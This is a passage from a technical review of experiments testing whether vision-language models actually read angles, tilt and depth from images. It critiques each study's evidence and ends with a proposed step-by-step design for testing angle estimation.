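| Knowing only the sign of the fold | 93% | 10.2° |

The last row gives the calculated score for a readout that assigns every convex fold the average slant of convex folds and every concave fold the average slant of concave folds. This readout does at least as well as the probes because most of the variation in the signed labels is between positive and negative values. The probes' scores therefore don't show that they recovered how steep the walls were. The result for optical slant is better evidence, because optical slant has no sign.

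The fine-tuned model's error is 4.7 degrees, less than half the lowest error possible from knowing only the sign. So with training, the language model can use more of the encoder's output than it normally does.

### Triangles under a tilted camera

An angle drawn on a flat surface also changes in the picture when the camera tilts. *Tri-Bench* (Bendkhale, 2026) tests four VLMs from 2025 on photographs of 100 triangles, each laid out inside a one-metre square of masking tape with coloured stickers at its corners. Bendkhale photographed each triangle from a level and a tilted camera position, with and without an everyday object in the scene. The models classified each triangle by its sides and by its angles, and estimated two side ratios and two angle differences.

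The tape makes it possible to undo the tilt. A point $(X, Y)$ on a flat surface appears in a photograph at

$$x = \frac{aX+bY+c}{gX+hY+1}, \qquad y = \frac{dX+eY+f}{gX+hY+1}$$

This mapping is called a *homography*. Each corner of the square gives two equations, so the four corners determine all eight constants. Reversing the mapping then gives the triangle's true shape. The prompt stated that the square lay in the same plane as the triangle. It didn't tell the models to correct for the tilt, or say explicitly that the answers should describe the real triangle and not its image.

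The table shows how often each model named the type correctly.

| True type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalene (no equal sides) | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Isosceles | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Equilateral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Acute | 78.3% | 72.4% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Obtuse | 88.3% | 80.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Right-angled | 0% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 0% |

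All four models called nearly every triangle scalene, and Qwen also called every triangle acute. They did the same in the level views, so the tilt can't explain it. Even in the full set of photographs, 39 of the 104 isosceles triangles, 15 of the 40 equilateral ones and 36 of the 120 right-angled ones kept their type in the image. The models seem to have given a default answer, much like the VLMs that judged slant. A triangle counted as isosceles only if two sides were within 3 percent of each other, so "scalene" is also a safe answer for a model that measures imprecisely.

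Bendkhale concludes that the models answered according to how the triangles look in the image. Their average score over all six questions was 69.0 percent when measured against the real triangles and 72.3 percent when measured against the shapes in the photographs. But much of this difference comes from the default answer, "scalene". The triangle is really scalene in 256 photographs and looks scalene in 322, so always answering "scalene" raises the average by 2.75 points when answers are scored against the image instead of the real triangle.

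The two Gemini models gained 5.6 points each, so about half of their gain remains after subtracting this effect. GPT-5 and Qwen gained only 0.7 and 1.5 points, so their answers to the other five questions together must have matched the real triangles slightly better than the images. The evidence for reading from the image plane therefore applies only to the Gemini models.

Tilting the camera lowered accuracy from 71.0 to 66.9 percent, while adding an object made almost no difference. These averages hide large errors in the angle estimates. The score divides each error by 180 degrees, so an answer 30 degrees off still counts as 83 percent accurate.

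### Height in the picture as a cue to distance

Judging which of two objects is farther away makes a useful comparison, because there VLMs do use the picture, and their errors go in a predictable direction. For a level camera at height $H$ above a flat floor, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears

$$v = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

below the horizon, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a camera height of 1.5 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 3 metres away is 500 pixels below the horizon and a point 6 metres away is 250 pixels below it. Farther objects on the floor therefore appear higher in the picture. On a ceiling, they appear lower.

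Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found that this cue often gives the right answer on existing tests. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about indoor scenes, the farther object was higher in 81 percent of the depth questions and lower in only 11 percent. In the rest, the two objects were at nearly the same height.

The researchers built SpatialTunnel, a set of rendered pictures of a square corridor, to separate height from distance. Two objects each move through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling while their distances stay fixed. The table gives accuracy for EmbSpatial-Bench and, for SpatialTunnel, the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

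| Model | EmbSpatial: farther object higher | EmbSpatial: farther object lower | Tunnel: farther object higher | Tunnel: farther object lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 56.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 77.6% | 36.0% |
| RoboRefer-2B, trained on spatial tasks | 87.0% | 59.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

Every model did worse when the farther object was lower. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the difference was 32 points on EmbSpatial-Bench but only 7 in the tunnel. Scenes with the farther object lower may also be harder for other reasons, so the tunnel gives the cleaner estimate of how much height matters. Qwen2.5-VL-3B clearly relied on height in the tunnel.

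Min and colleagues also report that the bias increases with more spatial training data, but their tunnel results show no steady trend. Molmo's gap was 8 points without fine-tuning, then 2, 18, 20 and 7 points as the fine-tuning set grew in four steps to 2 million examples.

Relative size is probably another such cue, besides height. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (2026) tested VLMs on eight cues, including texture gradients. On average, the models ordered objects by depth more accurately when height in the picture or relative size was among the cues.

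### Changing the depth signal inside the model

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) rendered scenes in which they could set the distance, apparent size and height of two objects separately, and asked eleven VLMs which object was closer. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94.4 percent of scenes when the closer object was larger and lower. Its accuracy fell to 50.2 percent when the closer object was smaller and to 42.8 percent when it was higher. As the researchers strengthened the misleading cue, the models' answers shifted gradually, which one would expect if the models weigh several cues.

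Height and size fit the definition of a shortcut. In the photographs the researchers used for their real-world tests, the lower object was closer in 76 percent of pairs with a clear difference in height, and the larger object was closer in 58 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size. VLMs learn from similar photographs. The rendered scenes in which these cues conflict with distance are unusual, though, because an object can be both closer and higher only if it doesn't rest on the same floor as the other. People might make some of the same errors, but the study didn't compare the models with people.

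Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activations still contained the right answer. A linear probe compared the activations for the two objects and identified the closer one in 99.0 percent of the height conflicts. The researchers had fitted the probe to scenes where size and height were unrelated to distance, so it could not have learned to use either as a shortcut.

They then tested whether this signal affects the model's answer. At one layer, they took the object that the probe classified as closer and shifted its activations in the probe's "closer" direction, and they shifted the other object's activations in the opposite direction. This strengthens the model's own depth signal without giving it the correct answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the shift.

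| Model | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, height conflict | Photographs, height conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2% → 90.8% | 42.8% → 71.4% | 75.0% → 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0% → 83.6% | 7.4% → 47.0% | 46.5% → 61.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0% → 44.8% | 24.2% → 32.2% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.6% → 53.4% | 46.8% → 57.0% | 52.8% → 47.2% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, shifts in random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the shift moved the answers in the opposite direction. The depth signal can therefore change this model's answers, but normally has too little influence to outweigh size and height. Telling the model to ignore the two cues made it slightly less accurate. The small or negative effects in InternVL3-38B and Gemma show that a signal may have little influence on the answer even when a probe can read it easily.

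Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar intervention for slant but did not carry it out. They did disable the attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's language model one at a time, and found that no single head was responsible for the anchoring.

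## Vision-language models: the angle in the encoder and the angle in the answer

When a VLM gives a wrong angle, the vision encoder may have lost the information, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. Benchmarks that score only the answers don't show which happened. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that BlindTest (2024), a set of seven tasks with generated pictures, and similar benchmarks don't separate a failure to encode what is in a picture from a failure to keep track of it while reasoning. In more recent experiments on flat figures, researchers try to separate the two, either by probing the encoder or by changing the question while keeping the picture the same.

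### The Watanabe illusion

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a picture in which a short line, tilted 23.5 degrees from the horizontal, is inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 evenly spaced dots run down the right edge. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but people tend to choose a lower one, as though the line were closer to horizontal than it is.

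The researchers asked 131 people which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. They put the same two questions to five VLMs, 60 times each, with a new conversation for every question. The last column of the table converts the count from the bottom into a position from the top, so that the two answers can be compared.

| Observer | Counting from the top (correct: 1) | Counting from the bottom (correct: 11) | Second answer as a position from the top |
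|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.0 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Random guessing | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When counting from the top, the models named the correct dot in only 2 of 299 answers. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that VLMs share the human bias. The models probably didn't learn the answer from descriptions of this illusion, because none of the four tested for recognition named it in 80 attempts.

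But the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every error is downward. Someone who chose dots at random would be off by 5 dots on average. Averaged over both questions, the two Qwen models and Claude were off by 4.9 to 5.2 dots, which is no better than guessing. Gemini and GPT-5.5 did worse, and people did slightly better, at 4.1.

The Qwen models and Claude also gave nearly the same number whichever end they counted from. Claude answered about four both times, but the fourth dot from the top and the fourth from the bottom are different dots. These models may have favoured a number instead of a place in the picture, much like the VLMs that answered 0 or 45 for slant. Gemini's two answers correspond to the same dot, the seventh.

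Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests use lines that hit a dot in the middle of the column, where errors could go in either direction. A bias towards the horizontal would still move the answers down, while a tendency to answer with a particular number would produce about the same answer for every line.

### What the encoder passes on

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's weights are public, so the researchers could fit linear probes to its vision encoder. They generated 68 pictures, showing each of 17 angles in four versions that differed in line length and in whether the circle was present. A probe on the encoder's last layer predicted the angle with a mean error of 2.23 degrees and an $R^2$ of 0.985. A second probe, fitted after the step that merges neighbouring patches for the language model, had a mean error of 2.43 degrees. Line length had little effect on either probe.

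Other probes estimated which dot the line pointed to, with mean errors of 0.61 and 0.71 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom, six to eight times the larger probe error. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on accurate information and that the bias arises later.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because it compares the probe's average error over 68 pictures with the model's error on one picture whose correct answer is at the end of the scale. If lines hit each of the 11 dots equally often, a model that always answered five would be off by about 2.8 dots on average, or four times the probe's error. Testing the model on all 68 pictures would give a fairer comparison.

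The small set of pictures also limits what the probe can show. The researchers tested it on one picture at a time after fitting it to the other 67, which would normally include three other pictures of the same angle. The probe could have learned to recognise the 17 angles individually instead of learning a rule that works for any angle. Holding out all four versions of an angle together would test this. If the line was always in about the same place, a linear probe might be able to read the angle from the raw pixels, so that would be a useful baseline.

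It is still plausible that the encoder represents the tilt accurately, because probes on other encoders recovered the orientation of gratings and the optical slant of walls from many more pictures. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the language model uses that information.

### From the encoder to the words

To find where the answer goes wrong, Watanabe and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. They began the model's reply with a fixed phrase and recorded the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 in each of the language model's 64 layers.

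After "The line would hit the", the probability of the correct digit, 1, rose steeply in layers 35 to 45 and peaked at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. It then fell to 0.04 in the last layer, where 5 was the most likely digit at 0.29. After "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most likely digit and ended at 0.94. The researchers infer that the model identifies the correct dot in its middle layers, and that later layers replace it when the task is a visual judgement.

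The lens result is ambiguous because the correct answer, 1, is also a natural first guess for any position in a list, and the same digit begins 10 and 11. It rose in the same layers after the phrase about the topmost dot, which the model could complete without using the line. A line that hits the seventh dot would be a better test. The explanation would be much more convincing if the digit 7 rose in the middle layers and 5 then replaced it.

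Most changes to the prompt barely helped. The average answer was usually 5.45, and it moved by at most 0.35 dots when the prompt named the illusion, told the model to ignore prior knowledge or asked it to describe the slope before answering. A hint that such lines usually hit a dot near the top moved the average to 4.20, and stating the correct answer moved it to 1.35. The researchers also tried 390 unrelated descriptions, such as that the model was a poet or lived without gravity, and the averages stayed between 5.5 and 6.4. They compare this with people, who still see an illusion when they know about it, but a habit of answering with a number near five would be just as hard to shift.

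### Parallel lines and right angles

In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) tested more than 45 language models and VLMs on 2,500 elementary geometry problems, such as whether two lines are parallel or an angle is a right angle. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Each problem came as text with coordinates, as a picture of labelled points, and as a picture of the complete figure. The best model scored about 65 percent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with about 74.5 percent for people, who saw only the points.

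The researchers also fitted linear probes to the vision encoder CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight yes-or-no tasks, each with 10,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. In one version they left the encoder unchanged, and in another they fine-tuned it together with the probe. The table shows accuracy on complete figures, where guessing gives 50 percent.

| Task | Encoder unchanged | Encoder fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
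| Is the angle a right angle? | 100% | 100% |
| Are the lines parallel? | 85% | 94% |
| Are the segments perpendicular? | 68% | 93% |
| All eight tasks | 92.6% | 97.4% |

The VLMs did much worse on the three angle tasks. With complete figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63 percent and Phi-3.5-Vision 52 percent, compared with 84 percent for the probe on the unchanged encoder. Abdullaeva and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains the geometric information but that current models don't access it.

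The comparison supports this only in part, because the probe learned each task from thousands of labelled examples, while the VLMs received only the question. Qwen2.5-VL also uses a different encoder from CLIP ViT-B/32. The VLMs didn't fail at every task, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on every complete figure when asked whether three points lie on a line or whether a segment is a diameter. The published scores contain at least one mistake, since the row for LLaVA-Mini with complete figures is identical to the row for Qwen2.5-7B with text alone.

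The unchanged encoder did much better on right angles than on perpendicular segments, although both tasks involve 90 degrees. A right angle has a recognisable local shape at the corner where its lines meet. Perpendicular segments can be far apart, so the model has to compare their orientations. The 68 percent result therefore suggests that an encoder can represent the tilt of each line without making the relation between them easy to extract. The tasks may also have differed in other ways. For example, if most of the other angles were far from 90 degrees, a rough estimate would have been enough to identify the right angles.

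A probe fitted to complete figures also did poorly on pictures that showed only the points. Even with fine-tuning, its accuracy across the eight tasks fell from 97.4 to 58.6 percent. Training on pictures of points raised this to 83.9 percent. The points determine the same geometry, but these pictures lack the drawn lines that the probe learned to use. The problem is unfamiliar input rather than a shortcut, because the drawn lines are part of the geometry.

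The abstract of *NoReGeo* states that fine-tuning alone doesn't produce geometric understanding. But the paper reports no results for a fine-tuned VLM, and fine-tuning the encoder raised the probe's accuracy. In the slant experiments, fine-tuning also made Qwen2.5-VL-3B far more accurate, at least on familiar kinds of picture, which contradicts the general claim.

### Putting angles in order

Chen and colleagues asked five VLMs to rank angles by size. Each of the 200 scenes contained 3 to 23 angles, each drawn as two rays with a red arc marking the side to measure. The angles ranged from 5 to 355 degrees, and any two in a scene differed by at least 5 degrees. In other scenes, the models ranked shapes of the same kind by size.

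The researchers measured the share of pairs in the correct order, where guessing gives 50 percent. They also drew a second version of each angle scene with the marked side shaded grey.

| Model | Sizes, plain | Angles, plain | Angles, shaded | Wrong side, plain | Wrong side, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.8% | 88.5% | 90.9% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.2% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
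| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 76.4% | 85.2% | 18.4% | 8.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 91.1% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 92.4% | 59.7% | 68.0% | 31.6% | 27.9% |

Every model ranked sizes better than angles, partly because some angles were harder to tell apart than any of the sizes. The closest sizes differed by 6 percent of the full range, and the closest angles by 1.4 percent. If the angles are random, about 9 percent of angle pairs are closer than the closest sizes. Guessing on all of those pairs would lower a model's score by about 4.4 points. That is roughly half of Claude's 8.3-point gap, but a much smaller share of the other models' gaps.

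The last two columns give the share of angles that a model seems to have measured on the wrong side of the rays, so that 351 degrees becomes 9 degrees. In one scene, Claude read such an angle as about 10 degrees without shading and about 350 degrees with it. The models rarely wrote down every angle, so the researchers inferred these errors from the rankings. They counted an angle below 90 or above 270 degrees as a wrong-side error if the model ranked it closer to the correct position for the other side's angle than to its own correct position.

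A simple calculation shows how much these errors matter. Suppose a model reads a random share $w$ of the angles from the wrong side and measures everything else perfectly. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, a pair with one wrong-side reading is in the right order half the time, and a pair with two is always reversed. The share of correct pairs is therefore

$$(1-w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2w(1-w) = 1-w$$

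For Gemini, $w$ is 18.4 percent without shading, which predicts 81.6 percent correct pairs. It scored 76.4 percent, so wrong-side readings could account for most of its errors. If so, shading should have added about 10 points, and it added 8.8. For Claude, wrong-side readings explain at most about 3 of the 11.5 points lost. These are rough estimates, because other large ranking errors can look like wrong-side readings. A random ranking would score about 48 percent on the researchers' measure.

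In a wrong-side reading, as when a model swaps the hands of a clock, the model may measure both rays correctly and still report the wrong angle. Chen and colleagues take the effect of shading as evidence that models lose track of the region they are measuring. Shading might instead add a new cue. If all the wedges have the same radius, a model could rank the angles by grey area, as with the sectors of a pie chart. Varying the radii would distinguish between these explanations.

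A model could also rank the angles in a scene from the direction of one ray alone, because the other ray pointed in the same direction for every angle and all the angles opened the same way round.

### A favoured direction for the letter E

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested VLMs with an eye chart for people who don't read Roman letters. The chart shows the letter E turned to the right, left, up or down, and the reader names each direction. They used four charts on which every E pointed the same way and two with mixed directions, each with 61 letters, plus an ordinary letter chart as a control. They gave the charts to four models through their chat interfaces, with and without extended reasoning.

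| Model | Accuracy, fast mode | Accuracy, reasoning mode | Most common wrong answer, fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | right (53% of errors) |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | down (80%) |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | right (73%) |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | right (59%) |

Gemini's errors are consistent with a model reporting how the letter normally looks. In fast mode, it read the chart of right-facing letters almost perfectly, but it got at most 11 percent of the letters right on each chart where they all faced left, up or down. Wasif and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the most common form when they are uncertain. An E almost always faces right in ordinary pictures, so a model can use the letter's identity as a shortcut to its direction.

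Claude's errors were different. In fast mode it read every E on the upward chart as pointing down, but it read the downward chart correctly. Upward and downward Es have strokes at the same angles and differ only in the position of the long stroke, so Claude got the orientation right but not the direction. It also read 98.7 percent of the letters on the mixed charts correctly. If those charts included a fair number of upward letters, it must have received enough information to recognise them.

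Claude's results through its programming interface point more directly to the language model. With the same pictures, Claude read 98.6 percent of the letters correctly when the prompt explained how to work out the direction, and 50.1 percent when it didn't. A vision encoder normally processes a picture without using the words of the question, so the difference probably arose after the encoder. In the chat interface, the explanation lowered Claude's accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and the reason can't be determined from the study.

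The precise percentages are less certain than the total of 50,420 letter judgements suggests. In fast mode, the models gave all 61 letters on a uniform chart the same answer in at least 96 percent of trials, so such a chart gives little more information than a single letter. The researchers also didn't record the exact model version at every session.

### Angles and figures without names

Models may also favour particular angles in flat drawings. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, adapted 20 visual tests from a battery that psychologists use to measure human abilities. They list a bias towards 45-degree diagonals among the failures of VLMs and suggest training on shapes that vary continuously. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for university students.

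One of their experiments suggests why some angles might be easier to report than others. Models received pictures paired with numbers and had to give the number for a particular picture. The pictures showed either familiar objects or abstract line figures on a 3-by-3 grid.

| Model | Objects, 10 pairs | Line figures, 10 pairs | Objects, 80 pairs | Line figures, 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 79% | 93% | 33% |
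| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 74% | 86% | 10% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 98% | 83% | 74% | 7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on concepts they can put into words. "Horizontal" and "diagonal" are common words, but there is no common word for a line at 37 degrees. A model that turns the picture into a verbal description before giving a number could therefore lose the exact tilt, even if the encoder had represented it accurately. The experiment doesn't test this for angles, though. Line figures on a small grid also resemble one another more than a chair resembles a fish, so they are easier to confuse whether or not they have names.

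### Remembered answers to famous illusions

A model that recognises a well-known figure can use its overall look as a shortcut and give the usual answer for that figure without measuring anything. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested this with new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion also had a reversed version and control pictures without the elements that cause it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a total of 460,800 answers to questions about 300 pictures, with thinking turned off and on.

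Several of the illusions involve tilt, including the Zöllner and Hering figures with their crossing lines. In the Fraser spiral, tilted pieces make closed circles look like a spiral, and the control leaves out the tilt. The Kanizsa figure uses notches in separate discs to suggest a triangle, and in the control the notches face outwards. The first column of the table averages both models with thinking off and on. The second shows how much more often Sonnet with thinking gave the usual answer to the illusion than to the control.

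| Figure | Usual illusion answer on control pictures | Increase when the illusion is present |
|---|---|---|
| Hering | 0% | 93 points |
| Zöllner | 13% | 83 points |
| Café wall | 28% | 38 points |
| Kanizsa triangle | 94% | −45 points |
| Fraser spiral | 99% | 0 points |
| Ouchi pattern | 100% | 0 points |

For the last three figures, the models apparently answered from the familiar shape. Sonnet even reported a triangle more often when the notches faced outwards. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer before giving their own. Without control pictures, all of these answers would have counted as evidence that the models see illusions as people do.

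The Hering and Zöllner results differ because the answers changed when the crossing lines were removed. Sonnet with thinking gave answers that depended on the relevant elements in 16 of the 25 illusions, even after the prompt had stated the truth. This rules out a remembered answer triggered by the general shape alone. The models may still have learned how people describe such patterns, and Watanabe notes that the data can't distinguish this from an effect of visual processing.

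Illusion answers were common when the question asked how the picture looked, but when it asked what was physically true, they fell to 13 percent for Haiku without thinking and to 3 percent or less in the other three settings. The models also detected real differences of 10 percent in length, size or brightness in control pictures, with accuracies from 77 to 100 percent. They could therefore judge many of these properties and report them when asked.

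Qwen2.5-VL-32B didn't respond this way to the line and the column of dots. Telling it to use only the geometry of the pixels only lowered its average answer from 5.45 to 5.20; the correct answer was 1. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it is another reason to suspect that Qwen's answer was a default number and not a human-like illusion.

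## How to test whether a model uses the geometry

Watanabe designed control pictures that could distinguish a remembered answer from one that depended on the figure. A test of angle estimation needs similar planning to distinguish shortcuts from weak evidence and faulty stimuli. The test has five steps, and each leaves an objection that a later step has to answer.

### Step 1: audit the generator

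The audit starts by checking whether the program that makes the pictures lets anything besides the geometry predict the label. The experimenter lists every other property of a picture, such as length, width, colour, noise and position, and trains a simple predictor to estimate the angle from these properties alone. If it does better on new pictures than a copy trained on shuffled labels, the pictures offer a possible shortcut. For undirected lines, the predictor should estimate $\sin 2\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, because a correlation with the angle in degrees can miss a relationship that wraps around at 180°.

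The list has to describe what the picture shows as well as the settings the program picks. In Bahador's line pictures, the start point is independent of the angle, but the midpoint depends on it. For 100-pixel lines, the midpoint's horizontal position correlates at 0.98 with the cosine of the label.

In the audit, the experimenter also checks whether each picture determines its label. They look for settings that have different labels but might look alike, such as the same line drawn from opposite ends, and compare the pixels. If two such pictures are identical, no model can get both right.

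If a property passes the audit, the model can't have learned to use it as a shortcut from this training set. But the audit covers only the properties someone thought to list, and few people would have listed the compression grid in Woehrer's photographs. A network that processes only small image patches, like the one Funke and colleagues used on contours, can reveal some local cues without a list. For a pretrained model, the experimenter can usually audit only the test pictures.

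### Step 2: cross the factors

Next, the experimenter combines every value of each property with every value of the others:

- **Angle:** 12 orientations, 15 degrees apart, from 4 to 169 degrees. Starting at 4 avoids 0, 45 and 90, so a model that favours these round numbers will make visible errors.
- **Length:** 20, 40, 60 and 80 pixels.
- **Width:** 2, 4 and 6 pixels.
- **Colour:** four colours, matched for contrast in the way proposed earlier for Bahador's lines.

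This gives 12 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 576 combinations. Drawing each one 20 times makes 11,520 pictures, or 240 for each pairing of angle and length. Each picture has new noise, and its midpoint comes from the same region for every combination. If the answers have a spread of 5 degrees, the average for a pairing is uncertain by about 0.3 degrees. The budget for testing a commercial VLM may allow only one drawing of each combination, which raises the uncertainty to 1.4 degrees.

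The error needs a sign and has to account for the wrap-around. For a true angle $\theta$ and an answer $\hat\theta$, it is

$$e = \big((\hat\theta - \theta + 90)\bmod 180\big) - 90$$

An answer of 5 degrees for a line at 170 therefore has an error of +15, not −165.

The experimenter then fits two statistical models. The first describes the average signed error as a sum of effects of angle, length, width and colour, plus a term that lets the effect of length differ between angles. The second describes the logarithm of the spread using the logarithm of length, along with angle, width and colour. If evidence strength alone explains the effect of length, the least-squares formula given earlier predicts that the spread is proportional to length to the power −1.5, which gives a slope of −1.5 in the second model. A much shallower slope would suggest that something else limits accuracy, such as rounding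 in the answers.

### The pull toward the training average

Line length can affect a model's average error even if the model doesn't use length as a shortcut, because a short line may give only weak evidence of its angle. A network trained with a squared-error penalty learns to output the average of all the labels that fit a picture. *Using neural networks for efficient evaluation of high multiplicity scattering amplitudes* (2020) gives a short derivation. For a picture $x$ with label $Y$, the expected penalty for an output $f$ is $f^2 - 2f\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$ plus a constant, which is smallest when $f = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$. If a line is short or faint, many angles fit it, and their average lies closer to the training-set average.

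The same pull toward the middle of the range occurs in other fields. The network in *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) estimated galaxy properties such as dust temperature. It underestimated the highest values and overestimated the lowest, although its errors averaged almost zero. The paper attributes this to information the inputs lacked.

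For angles that vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a geometric reading $g$ with noise $s$, the best answer is

$$\hat\theta = m + k(g - m), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

if both follow a normal distribution and the angles stay well within a half turn. Suppose $\sigma$ is 20 degrees and the noise is 10 degrees for short lines, so $k$ is 0.8. For lines twice as long, the noise is about 3.5 degrees and $k$ is 0.97.

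The table shows the average answers of two networks. In the first network's training set, the angles averaged 45 degrees for both short and long lines. In the second network's, they averaged 30 degrees for short lines and 60 for long ones, with the same standard deviation of 20 degrees around each average.

| True angle | No correlation, short line | No correlation, long line | Learned correlation, short line | Learned correlation, long line |
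|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 21.0° | 15.9° | 18.0° | 16.4° |
| 45° | 45.0° | 45.0° | 42.0° | 45.5° |
| 75° | 69.0° | 74.1° | 66.0° | 74.5° |

Testing several angles shows that the two networks respond to length differently. At 75 degrees, both give higher answers for longer lines, and this result alone could wrongly suggest that both use length as a shortcut. But in the first network, the effect of length vanishes at 45 degrees and reverses at 15. In the second, the average error is zero at 30 degrees for short lines but at 60 degrees for long ones.

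The test is to find, for each length, the angle at which the average signed error crosses zero. If this angle is the same for every length, the errors come from a general pull toward the average angle. If it changes with length, the network has learned to associate length with angle.

The crossing is hard to locate for long lines because their errors are small. In the example, the average error changes by only 0.03 degrees for each degree of tilt, so an uncertainty of 0.3 degrees in the error becomes 10 degrees in the crossing. The test is clearer if noise is added to the long lines until they are as hard to read as the short ones. The first network then gives the same average answers at both lengths, while the second gives answers 6 degrees higher for long lines at every angle. These results assume that the training pictures included some lines with that much noise, so that the network learned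 to rely on them less.

An experimenter who trains the network can prevent the pull by spreading the training angles evenly over the half turn and using the doubled-angle code, so that no orientation is more common than another. *Weak-lensing shear measurement with machine learning* (2018), which measures slight distortions in the shapes of galaxies, also recommends training a network on several versions of the noise for each target value. An experimenter can't take either precaution with a VLM that is already trained, and the crossing may instead reveal a preferred answer, such as 45 degrees.

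### Step 3: cue conflicts and held-out values

If length was correlated with angle in training, testing the network on lines that break the correlation shows which of the two it follows, as the WCST-ML pictures did for colour and orientation. Varying the size of the mismatch also shows how much weight the network gives length. In the earlier example, a line's length in pixels was its angle plus 20, so the experimenter could draw 40-degree lines that are 50, 60, 70 and 80 pixels long. If every 10 extra pixels raise the network's answer by 2.5 degrees, length has a weight of one quarter, because a network that used only length would raise its answer by 10 degrees.

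When several methods could explain a model's answers, the test images should distinguish between all of them. Funke and colleagues describe *controversial stimuli*, images made so that two candidate models respond differently. For angles, the candidates could be the structure tensor, a rule based on length and a rule based on position. The experimenter would then pick lines for which these three give answers at least 30 degrees apart.

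The objection to cue-conflict tests is that unfamiliar combinations of cue and geometry may cause errors by themselves, so only errors in the direction the cue predicts count as evidence of a shortcut.

Held-out values need even more caution, because unfamiliarity alone can make a network fail, as in the closed-contour test. If a network fails on lines 10 pixels wide, the experimenter can narrow down the cause by training it briefly on these lines at three of the twelve angles, then testing it on the other nine. If accuracy also returns at the other nine, the network probably had a general way of estimating angles and only needed to adjust to the wider lines. If it returns only at the three trained angles, the network has learned those cases separately.

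Success does not prove that the network uses the geometry either, since Funke and colleagues stress that several mechanisms can solve the same task. For example, a network could store a template for each training angle and output the angle of the best match, which would tolerate small changes in width. If training left out all angles between 30 and 60 degrees, the simplest network of this kind would output about 30 or 60 for a line at 45, but one that blends neighbouring templates could still pass.

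### Step 4: check that the answers are consistent

The fourth step compares a model's answers with one another. Rotating a line by a known amount should change the answer by the same amount, and mirroring the picture should change an answer of 20 degrees to 160. These checks don't need correct labels, so they also work on photographs.

Each check misses some faults. For a line at 20 degrees, the table shows how far four faulty rules deviate from the expected change when the experimenter turns or mirrors the whole picture around its centre.

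| Rule | Turn by 45° | Turn by 90° | Mirror left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| True angle plus 10° | 0° | 0° | 20° |
| True angle, pushed 5° away from the nearest horizontal or vertical | 10° | 0° | 0° |
| Direction from the picture's centre to the line's midpoint | 0° | 0° | 0° |

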